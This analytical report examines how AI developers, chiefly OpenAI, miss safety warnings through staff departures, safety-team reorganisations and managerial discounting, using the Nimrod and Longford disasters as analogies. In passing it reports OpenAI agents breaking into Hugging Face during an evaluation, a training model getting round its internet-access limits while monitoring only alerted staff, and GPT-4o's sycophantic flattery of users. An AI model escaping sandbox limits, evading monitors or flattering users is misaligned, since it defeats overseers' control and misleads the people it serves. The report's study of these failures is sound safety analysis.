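Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He gave no specific reason, though he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also described pressure to set aside what mattered most and planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). These remarks do not establish that Anthropic ignored a particular warning.

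Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's agents. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. He wanted companies to report near misses and progress towards AI that improves itself, and to let outsiders check that they meet minimum standards (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*).

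Josh Engels made the same move from Google DeepMind at about the same time. He had enjoyed his work there and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he left because of how high he thought the stakes were, and he planned to study where misaligned behaviour comes from and whether current safeguards are good enough. Neither he nor Benton said a manager had ignored a warning from them.

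Staff who leave can also return. Aleksander Madry, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team until mid-2024, left in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful. He returned in October, saying that AI progress had entered a different regime in which safety had to become a central priority (Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026)). OpenAI got back someone who remembered how the Preparedness team began, although he had been away during the Hugging Face incident.

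### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is the one most relevant to missed warnings, because he criticised how the company guards against its own mistakes. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

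OpenAI follows what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, finds problems and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that they grow as models become more capable. He pointed to nuclear power plants and busy airports as better examples. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him on their "layers of redundancy", which keep an inevitable human error from leading to disaster. In his view, OpenAI and its competitors work with far less redundancy and rigour, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown.

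His examples included the Hugging Face incident and a later failure disclosed by OpenAI, in which a model in training got round limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to stop the model automatically but only alerted staff. This supports his argument awkwardly, because OpenAI had installed a second layer and it failed when needed. Extra layers are not enough if nobody tests them, and they can also fail together, as the O-rings on Challenger did.

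Robinson did not blame turnover, but turnover does more harm when a company relies on one person or one check. If only one person knows why a safeguard exists, the company can lose that knowledge when they resign. A company with several independent checks could lose a good reviewer and still catch the next warning.

The employee who quit OpenAI called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, and did not accuse them of carelessness (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)). But he thought the pace of work made it next to impossible to change the company's thinking from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He had lost faith in what Hirschman calls "voice", which means trying to change an organisation from within instead of leaving it.

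According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It had both paused training and held back models that year. That answers the charge that it never slows down, but not the complaint that a single error can still get through. Robinson knew the company's safety reporting very well, so his judgement deserves attention, but the failures he cited were already public, and the essay doesn't show that comparable companies have fewer.

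### What the departures can prove

People who resign with a public warning are not a random sample of all leavers. Most people who leave say nothing publicly, and reporters have little reason to write about a safety researcher who moves to a better-paid job. Those who do make the news also leave for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig, for example, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in the same week as Sharma, objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

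Public statements by departing staff were even less representative before mid-2024. OpenAI had required departing employees to either sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the practice became public in May 2024. The silence of people who left before then therefore doesn't show that they were content.

Calculating a departure rate requires a count of everyone in comparable jobs, and the available figures are rough. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition for slower AI development were 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. That would put total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If only a tenth of them left each year, there would be about 1,400 to 1,700 departures, compared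 with a few dozen in the news. The number of publicised cases could double without noticeably changing the overall rate.

Kokotajlo's estimate is more useful here because it covers a defined group. A fall from 30 people to 16 is a loss of 47%, far above the roughly 18% that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI as a whole in a typical year. But the estimate comes from one former employee and covers an unusually turbulent period, and OpenAI did not confirm it. It makes it likely that OpenAI lost a lot of safety knowledge in 2024, but doesn't show that anyone missed a warning in 2026 as a result.

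After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Fast growth alone could explain most of this. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its staff have been there that long, so Robinson's tenure, too, is easy to misread as a sign of high turnover.

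Safety staff who leave may also draw more attention to their warnings than they could from inside. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post of 9 September led to a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the heads of AI companies then added to by calling for a slowdown. But a general warning about the future of AI doesn't help a responder decide which alert to take seriously, and former employees usually can't share the confidential details that would.

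Moving to an outside evaluator could preserve more of what departing staff know. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though not to its model designs. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's published reports, but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A researcher who moves to an evaluator may still spot a failing safeguard and tell the company about it. But they would no longer be on call when it fails, and somebody inside the company would still have to decide to stop the run.

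## What happens to warnings when safety teams are reorganised?

A reorganisation can cause warnings to be missed even if nobody leaves. Official inquiries have linked reorganisations to two fatal accidents, firmly for a British military aircraft and more tentatively for an Australian gas plant. OpenAI has closed, split or merged several safety teams since 2024, but nobody has shown that this made it miss a warning.

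### How a reorganisation can break a warning's path

A hypothetical developer has a nine-person team that tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and self-improvement. Managers split the team by subject and move three people into each of three research groups. All nine keep their jobs and run much the same tests as before.

One of the hacking testers then sees a model behaving oddly. She would once have told her team leader, but her new manager has never dealt with such a report and asks her to raise it at the monthly review. The old team also monitored a shared test server, but this was in nobody's job description, so none of the three groups has taken it on. Under the written procedure, the head of the testing team can stop a run, but that post no longer exists, and everyone is too busy with handovers and new targets to correct the document. The manager who now decides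 the tester's pay must also finish the model on time, so it is awkward for the tester to insist on a delay.

Nine people form 36 pairs, and every pair met regularly while they were one team. After the split, only nine pairs still do, three in each group. The other 27 have to make an effort to stay in touch, and a problem that involves both hacking and self-improvement now belongs to two groups.

Much of this damage fades as people learn the new arrangements, unless another reorganisation comes first. Reorganising can also help. The tester now sits beside the people who train the model, so she may hear about a risky experiment before it starts.

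### The Nimrod: years of change and an "orphaned" risk

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. It had just refuelled in mid-air, and escaped fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The government commissioned an independent inquiry from a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) criticises individuals and companies, but it also has a long chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, on how the Ministry of Defence had reorganised itself.

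In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics branches of the army, navy and air force. The head of the new organisation set a target of cutting its costs by a fifth in about five years, and by mid-2002 it had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Haddon-Cave accepted that some reform was overdue, but thought the ministry had become almost addicted to change.

The ministry also moved from having engineering and safety specialists oversee many kinds of equipment to having about 100 project teams, each looking after particular equipment from purchase to disposal. Managers removed the layers above the teams to give their leaders more freedom, and the ministry weakened the checks from outside the projects. Haddon-Cave argued that a reorganisation like this calls for stronger outside checks, because project leaders tend to concentrate on deadlines and budgets.

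| Date | Change | What the RAF lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF | A senior engineer who personally questioned the officers in charge of each aircraft type |
| 2002 | A joint body for all three services replaced the Inspectorate of Flight Safety | Many of its dedicated flight safety staff |
| 2004 | Technical support for land, sea and air merged | Much of its ability to find trends in maintenance records |
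| April 2005 | A senior officer dropped out of the chain of responsibility for airworthiness | The nearest superior with a duty to check on project leaders |
| About 2005 | The "Role Office" at headquarters wound down | An office that looked for trends across bases; staff at the Nimrods' own base did not know where its work had gone |

The RAF had also received a clear warning in July 1998, when a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported that the Nimrod force was short of people, losing experience and trying to do as much as before with fewer working aircraft. According to notes of a meeting that September, officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The reorganisation can't explain their reaction, because it had barely begun. But four years later it abolished the inspectorate, which made it less likely that anyone would repeat the warning.

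George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, had to make savings, support two wars and keep 30-year-old aircraft flying past their planned retirement. The letter setting out his responsibilities put airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs. Until 2005, none of his immediate managers was an engineer. Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber and a colleague gave too little attention to the safety case, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. The safety case missed the risks that led to the loss of XV230. Auditors noticed nothing wrong and in 2004 described the team's safety management as "comprehensive and robust". Audits at the time tended to check whether teams followed procedures. Responsibility for risk had become so widely shared that Haddon-Cave described "everyone involved but no-one responsible".

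Haddon-Cave called the organisational failures a causal factor in the loss and said they had contributed significantly to the project team's mistakes, but he admitted that it was difficult to identify the effect of any one change.

The dates support his caution. The team and its contractors worked on the safety case from April 2001 to March 2005, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The senior officer left the chain of responsibility on 1 April 2005, too late to affect that work. At most, the departure made it less likely that someone would reopen the document in the 17 months before the fire. The loss of trend analysis is more closely related to the accident, because the review found that nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks. That gap may predate the 2004 merger, however.

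Other explanations have little to do with reorganisation. The extract describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and people in a stable organisation could have believed the same. A self-published critique, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, dates the decline to much larger cuts in the airworthiness budget from 1991, and contends that the later savings had little or no effect on airworthiness. Haddon-Cave's access to witnesses and records gives his judgement more weight, but he was explaining the loss of one aircraft. About 25 project teams answered to the same senior officer as Baber's and went through similar changes. Comparing all their safety cases would test the effect of reorganisation better than studying the Nimrod alone.

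### Longford: the engineers who moved to Melbourne

An explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and seriously injured eight on 25 September 1998. The state of Victoria lost most of its gas supply for almost two weeks, at a cost of about A$1.3 billion, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

Pumps that circulated warm oil shut down, and without the oil a metal heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle. It broke when operators let warm oil back in. An engineer might well have recognised the danger, but Esso had moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne, about 200 kilometres away, in 1992. *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (Clarke, 2000) describes this move and the changes Esso made to the roles of operators and maintenance staff between 1993 and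 1997.

Operators could still get engineering support from Melbourne, but an operator who doesn't know that a cold vessel can shatter has no reason to phone an expert about it. An engineer walking past might have seen frost on the pipework and asked about it. The move therefore left the formal route for warnings open but made it less likely that anyone would recognise a warning sign.

The Royal Commission chaired by Daryl Dawson published its report, *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (Dawson, 1999), the following year. The commission mainly blamed Esso's management and criticised the training of both operators and supervisors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999).

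The commissioners were far more guarded about the engineers' transfer. They considered it alongside other reductions in supervision and a hazard study that Esso had failed to carry out. To the extent that these resulted from a desire to control costs, they wrote, Esso's policies "may have been a contributing factor". The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a left-wing outlet that thought the Commission had let Esso off too lightly, quoted this passage. It leaves open why Esso moved the engineers and how much difference the move made. The commissioners did firmly conclude that staff lacked the knowledge to deal with the shutdown. Moving the engineers away is one plausible reason, but poor training is another.

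The sociologist Andrew Hopkins gave expert evidence to the Commission, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Lessons from Longford*. In his book of the same name, Hopkins (2000) attributed the explosion to failures including unheeded warning signs, poor communication, weak auditing and a failure to learn from the past. The engineers' absence could have made most of these worse. Still, better training or the hazard study, had it been done, might have prevented the explosion even with the engineers in Melbourne.

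Esso was also cutting jobs, so the effect of the move is harder to isolate. Its workforce fell by 16% between 1992 and 1998, and the number of maintenance jobs halved, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Inexperience is a less likely explanation. Ronald Rawson, the area operator at the time of the explosion, told the same outlet that he had worked for Esso since 1968.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

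By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three main safety teams. Safety Systems dealt with existing models and products, Preparedness assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, and Superalignment studied how to control AI much smarter than people. The company has reorganised this work repeatedly since then.

| Date | Change | Could it have affected the warnings of May to July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
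| May 2024 | OpenAI disbanded Superalignment as its two leaders left, and moved its work into other research teams | Possibly, but only indirectly |
| October 2024 | It disbanded AGI Readiness, a policy advisory team, as Miles Brundage left | Unlikely, given the team's role |
| Early 2025 | It spread preparedness work across several teams after the head of Preparedness changed jobs | Possibly |
| February 2026 | It disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and the public | Unlikely, given the team's role |
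| July 2026 (reported on the 10th) | It put safety and research under one executive as its head of safety left | Not the warnings up to 5 July, unless planning for the merger had distracted people |
| End of July 2026 | It disbanded Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this | No, too late |

The July merger coincided with Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of Safety Systems. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest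 Executive Departure* (2026) describes a larger leadership shake-up in which other senior people were also changing jobs.

The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI called the change "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that chief executive Sam Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests". OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety.

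Constantin points out that the two accounts agree on how OpenAI divided the work. They disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. For someone with a warning, it matters more whether those people share what they know than whether they are called a team, because recognising a problem like OpenAI's message board takes more than one kind of expertise.

Most changes reported since the start of October have involved individuals. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and denying that it had punished them for raising concerns, according to the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He believed he was fired for warning that the company was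 losing its ability to monitor what agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either way METR lost a contact who knew the incident well.

Other developers place safety staff close to research. In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from a separate research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build its models. Later that year, Anthropic made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responsible for its main safety policy. Kaplan's two roles could conflict much as Glaese's could. Neither company has published enough to show whether these changes helped warnings get through.

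### Did reorganisation contribute to the Hugging Face incident?

News of the July merger came out one day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The merger cannot explain how staff handled the earlier warnings unless it affected people before it was announced. The timing also doesn't show that the merger caused what followed, since OpenAI reports no alert between 8 July and 19 July whose handling the merger could have disrupted.

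Preparing a merger can distract managers before they announce it. Haddon-Cave found that staff at the British ministry spent much of their time devising changes and reporting on them, as well as dealing with the results. If the OpenAI managers who should have heard about the message board spent late June planning a new structure, they may have had less attention for other matters. But no published evidence shows that they were planning one then, or that the June alert would otherwise have reached them.

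The earlier reorganisations had more time to cause harm. Repeated reorganisation could produce the scattered information and unclear escalation rules that OpenAI has admitted to, but so could fast growth at a company that had never written clear rules. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know who managed the team that saw the board in May, whether that had changed in the previous year, and whether anyone on the team had tried to report it to a person or channel that no longer handled such reports. Even one misdirected report would be stronger evidence than the timing of the reorganisations.

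The merger could also have contributed to the delay of more than five hours in stopping the evaluation on 19 July, when Jain was new to her post. However, OpenAI has not said that anyone was unsure who could order the stop.

### Should safety teams be separate?

Chen argues that the merger gives safety staff an earlier and more direct role in research. A separate team that first sees a model shortly before its release can do little more than approve it, delay it or ask for extra filters. Staff who help to plan the training can change a badly designed test before anyone runs it. The message board supports Chen's case because it began in a training run, and a safety specialist working beside the researchers might have understood it in May.

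Critics want a separate team so that its members can object to a launch without contradicting the manager who decides their careers, and so that everyone knows who is responsible for the risk. Constantin made a similar point about Preparedness, writing that no single team "now holds the whole picture". OpenAI can reply that Jain has the whole picture, but a head of safety with many other duties may not have time to connect two odd results from different groups.

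The Longford and Nimrod cases support different sides of this dispute. At Longford, the experts were too far from the work to notice what the operators did not know. The Nimrod project did not separate safety from delivery enough. Baber was both project leader and project engineer, the person meant to insist on safety and good practice. The ministry let project leaders hold both roles if they were qualified engineers. Haddon-Cave saw a natural tension between the roles, but noted that the arrangement was standard at the time and hard to criticise without hindsight.

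A developer can try to combine close contact with independence by having a safety researcher work with the training team every day while someone outside that team decides her pay and promotion. Making a safety team separate also doesn't guarantee its independence if it relies on others for resources. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised it.

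Britain chose a combination of this kind for military aircraft. In December 2005, nine months before the fire, a ministry study had concluded that a stand-alone aviation safety authority was unnecessary. After Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the government created one, the Military Aviation Authority, which was formed on 1 April 2010 (Military Aviation Authority, 2014). RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* notes that Haddon-Cave stopped short of suggesting that the project teams or their leaders be weakened. He later told an oil and gas conference, in a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, that many of his 84 recommendations aimed to clarify responsibilities and simplify procedures.

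The number of objections from safety staff will not settle whether integration is working at an AI developer. Suppose safety staff make 40 formal objections in the year before a merger and 20 in the year after. Chen could say that staff now fix problems before they need to object, and his critics could say that staff have learned to keep quiet. Outside assessors could help decide between these explanations. If they also found about half as many serious problems as before, in similar models and with similar effort, integration would probably be working. If they found just as many, including some that safety staff had known about and not reported, the critics would have the better case.

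Chen's side would gain support if safety specialists saw warning signs sooner after the merger, or changed more experiments before those experiments began. The case for a separate team would be stronger if objections became rarer as launch dates approached, or if staff facing a real alert could not agree on who was responsible for it. OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors in November 2026, four months after the merger, so the assessors' new work cannot show directly how warnings were handled before it. OpenAI's own logs and messages might, because they should record when a warning sign first appeared and when a safety specialist first heard about it.

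## Why do managers discount warnings, and can other routes carry them?

Warnings can go unheeded even in a stable, experienced team, because an employee may decide not to voice a concern or a manager may hear it and carry on. The usual explanations are fear, money and deadlines, which are rival explanations to inexperience, turnover and reorganisation. In three publicly known cases at OpenAI, staff raised concerns and the company went ahead anyway, but only one case contains direct evidence of pressure to ship.

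### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries. Of these, 34 (85%) remembered at least one important concern that they had not felt able to raise with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued. Others expected speaking up to change nothing, or feared punishment. Some mentioned their own inexperience or short time in the job, so silence is partly a staffing problem. The sample was small, and a single unraised concern was enough for someone to be counted, so the study shows that the experience is common but doesn't measure what share of warnings go unspoken.

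Employees sometimes keep quiet even when no manager has threatened them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that many employees follow unwritten rules, such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data. The rule about data is particularly harmful at an AI developer, where an early sign of a problem is often just a strange transcript.

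Amy Edmondson had earlier found that a low count of recorded errors can be misleading. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared medication errors in eight hospital units. The rate of detected errors varied about tenfold, and units whose members rated their leadership and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors, the opposite of what she had expected. A research assistant who did not know the results then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

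Staff on the open units were probably hiding fewer errors rather than making more. For example, if one unit makes 20 errors and its staff disclose 15, while another makes 40 and its staff disclose 8, the safer unit looks almost twice as bad. The study covered only eight units, which is too few to be sure, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But it is a good reason not to reward an AI team for having few safety reports.

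Edmondson (1999) followed this with *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a study of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. Teams with more of it were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and people outside the teams rated their work more highly. She measured most of this at one time, so success may also have made team members feel safe.

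### How bad news softens on the way up

Concerns that employees voice can still weaken as they are passed up the hierarchy. Rosen and Tesser (1970), in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, found that people asked to relay a message were less willing to pass on bad news than good. Read (1962), in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, compared what managers at three companies told their bosses with the problems they had, and found that the managers who most wanted promotion gave the least accurate picture, especially if they did not trust their boss.

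A warning can weaken as it passes up through management, even if nobody lies. An engineer might report that agents are reaching the internet and recommend stopping the run. Her manager tells the director that the team is looking into unexpected network activity. The director then tells an executive that there are some sandbox issues, which the team has under control. Each version is defensible, but the executive doesn't learn that the engineer recommended stopping the run.

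The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, found a gap of this kind at NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about one in 100, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000.

A manager may also have a reason to go ahead after hearing an accurate warning. Suppose that a delay would cost a developer $10 million, while ignoring a correct warning would cause $500 million in damage, of which the company would bear $100 million. If the warning has a 5% chance of being correct, going ahead has an expected cost of $25 million in total, including $5 million to the company. Delaying would therefore lower the total expected cost but raise the company's share.

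Softening a warning makes the decision worse even for the company. If the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster, the company's expected loss is $20 million, and even an executive who considered only the company's losses would wait. But if each of three managers halves the apparent risk, the executive hears 2.5%, expects to lose $2.5 million, and goes ahead. An investigator who examined only the executive's decision would find it reasonable.

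Managers have to discount some warnings, because staff at a large developer raise many concerns and the company cannot stop work for all of them. Managers who ignore warnings may have good reasons, so their replies to those warnings are the evidence worth having.

### The emails about monitoring

A New York Times report of 29 September 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security protocols.

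OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged a need to move faster on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. He did not dispute the emails in the quoted reply.

This is the best public evidence that commercial pressure led OpenAI executives to reject a warning. The Times saw the messages, and the executives gave the schedule as their reason. The employees had identified a real weakness, since OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations behind the July attack. A more experienced monitoring team would not have helped if executives had decided against monitoring the tests.

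The Times did not publish the emails in full, and the employees stayed anonymous. It isn't clear which tests they meant or what extra monitoring they wanted. Executives might have refused an expensive general programme without realising that a cheap version would cover the most dangerous tests.

People outside the company had similar trouble. Researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. His report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. Warnings that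 get through only because the sender has friends at the company can easily fail once those friends leave.

OpenAI does sometimes listen to warnings. The same article reports that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised security concerns. This was after the Hugging Face attack, which would have made ignoring them much more embarrassing.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

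In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

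OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update were generally good, though none of those it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. People also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI on having to choose between these positive results and the testers' doubts. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

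Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests override the human "vibe checks" (Willison (2025)). The A/B tests were particularly poor evidence here because many people enjoy flattery, so the model's flattery may itself have produced the results that reassured OpenAI.

OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline, so this case is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than the emails are. It fits a preference for measurements over judgement. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it, and the testers who sensed a problem could not prove it. As far as the account shows, these testers were not new and did raise their concerns. But no rule gave any weight to a doubt they could not explain. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception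 and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to pay more attention to testers' qualitative feedback.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The most serious case concerns a ChatGPT user rather than a model. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school, then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account over conversations about gun violence.

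About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do about Van Rootselaar's messages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to tell the Canadian police, but leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account. It says it found no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its threshold for contacting the police, and that it also weighs privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the attack.

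Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations factors played a part. In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)).

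The plaintiffs' allegation about Lehane was unproven when they made it. If it is true, corporate interests overruled trained specialists. The established facts also support a simpler explanation, that employees raised a warning properly and leaders applied too strict a threshold.

OpenAI has almost conceded as much about the threshold. Its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules. Those rules allow that someone may be planning violence without discussing the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company made at least some of these changes several months before the letter of 26 February, so it may have had the looser criteria before the attack. O'Leary does not mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI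 had banned under the stricter criteria.

Rechecking would also have a drawback, because looser rules send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting. Outsiders do not know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed, so they cannot say how unusual this warning looked in June 2025. Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

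All three cases became public because something went wrong afterwards, so they show that experienced people can raise a warning and lose the argument, but not how often this happens.

### Routes around the managers

If the manager who hears a warning has a reason to dismiss it, employees need another way to raise it. The other routes differ most in what the recipient can force the company to hand over or do.

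| Route | Who receives the warning | What they can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Access to records and staff, if the board grants it | They cannot make executives act |
| Board committee | Directors | Reports from executives; the full board can reverse decisions | Much of their information comes from executives |
| California's SB 53 | A colleague with power to fix the problem, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Officials can investigate and go to court | It protects only some staff and some disclosures |
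| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists | Only what their agreement allows | The company negotiates the agreement |
| Regulator or court | Officials or a judge | Documents and testimony | Slow, and the company can contest orders |

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for internal audit in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), using a framework from banking and other industries. The people who build and run AI models manage risk in their daily work, a risk or compliance team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

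Schuett (2024) argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from whistleblowers. He also cautioned that audit adds friction, that executives can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice.

Internal audit would help more with the problem in the OpenAI emails than with a weekend alert. An auditor could list the company's riskiest evaluations, check which ones had monitors, and report the gaps to directors. That takes weeks, too slow for a responder who found agents on a message board that morning. The case for audit at AI developers also rests mostly on analogy, because nobody has published a comparison of developers with and without it.

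Auditors can find a serious problem and still not prevent the harm, as happened at Barings Bank. In the summer of 1994, an internal audit warned that Nick Leeson controlled both trading and the settlement of trades in Singapore, which allowed him to get round the bank's controls. Managers did not separate the roles in time, and his hidden losses destroyed the bank in 1995.

A board committee has more power, but its members or the company's executives may react badly if an employee contacts it directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had sent board members a memo about weak security, that the company had reprimanded him for it, and that he was told the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his firing. The stated reason was an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared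 only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees a legal route for warnings. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Staff need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. They may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. An employee punished for reporting can sue and recover legal fees.

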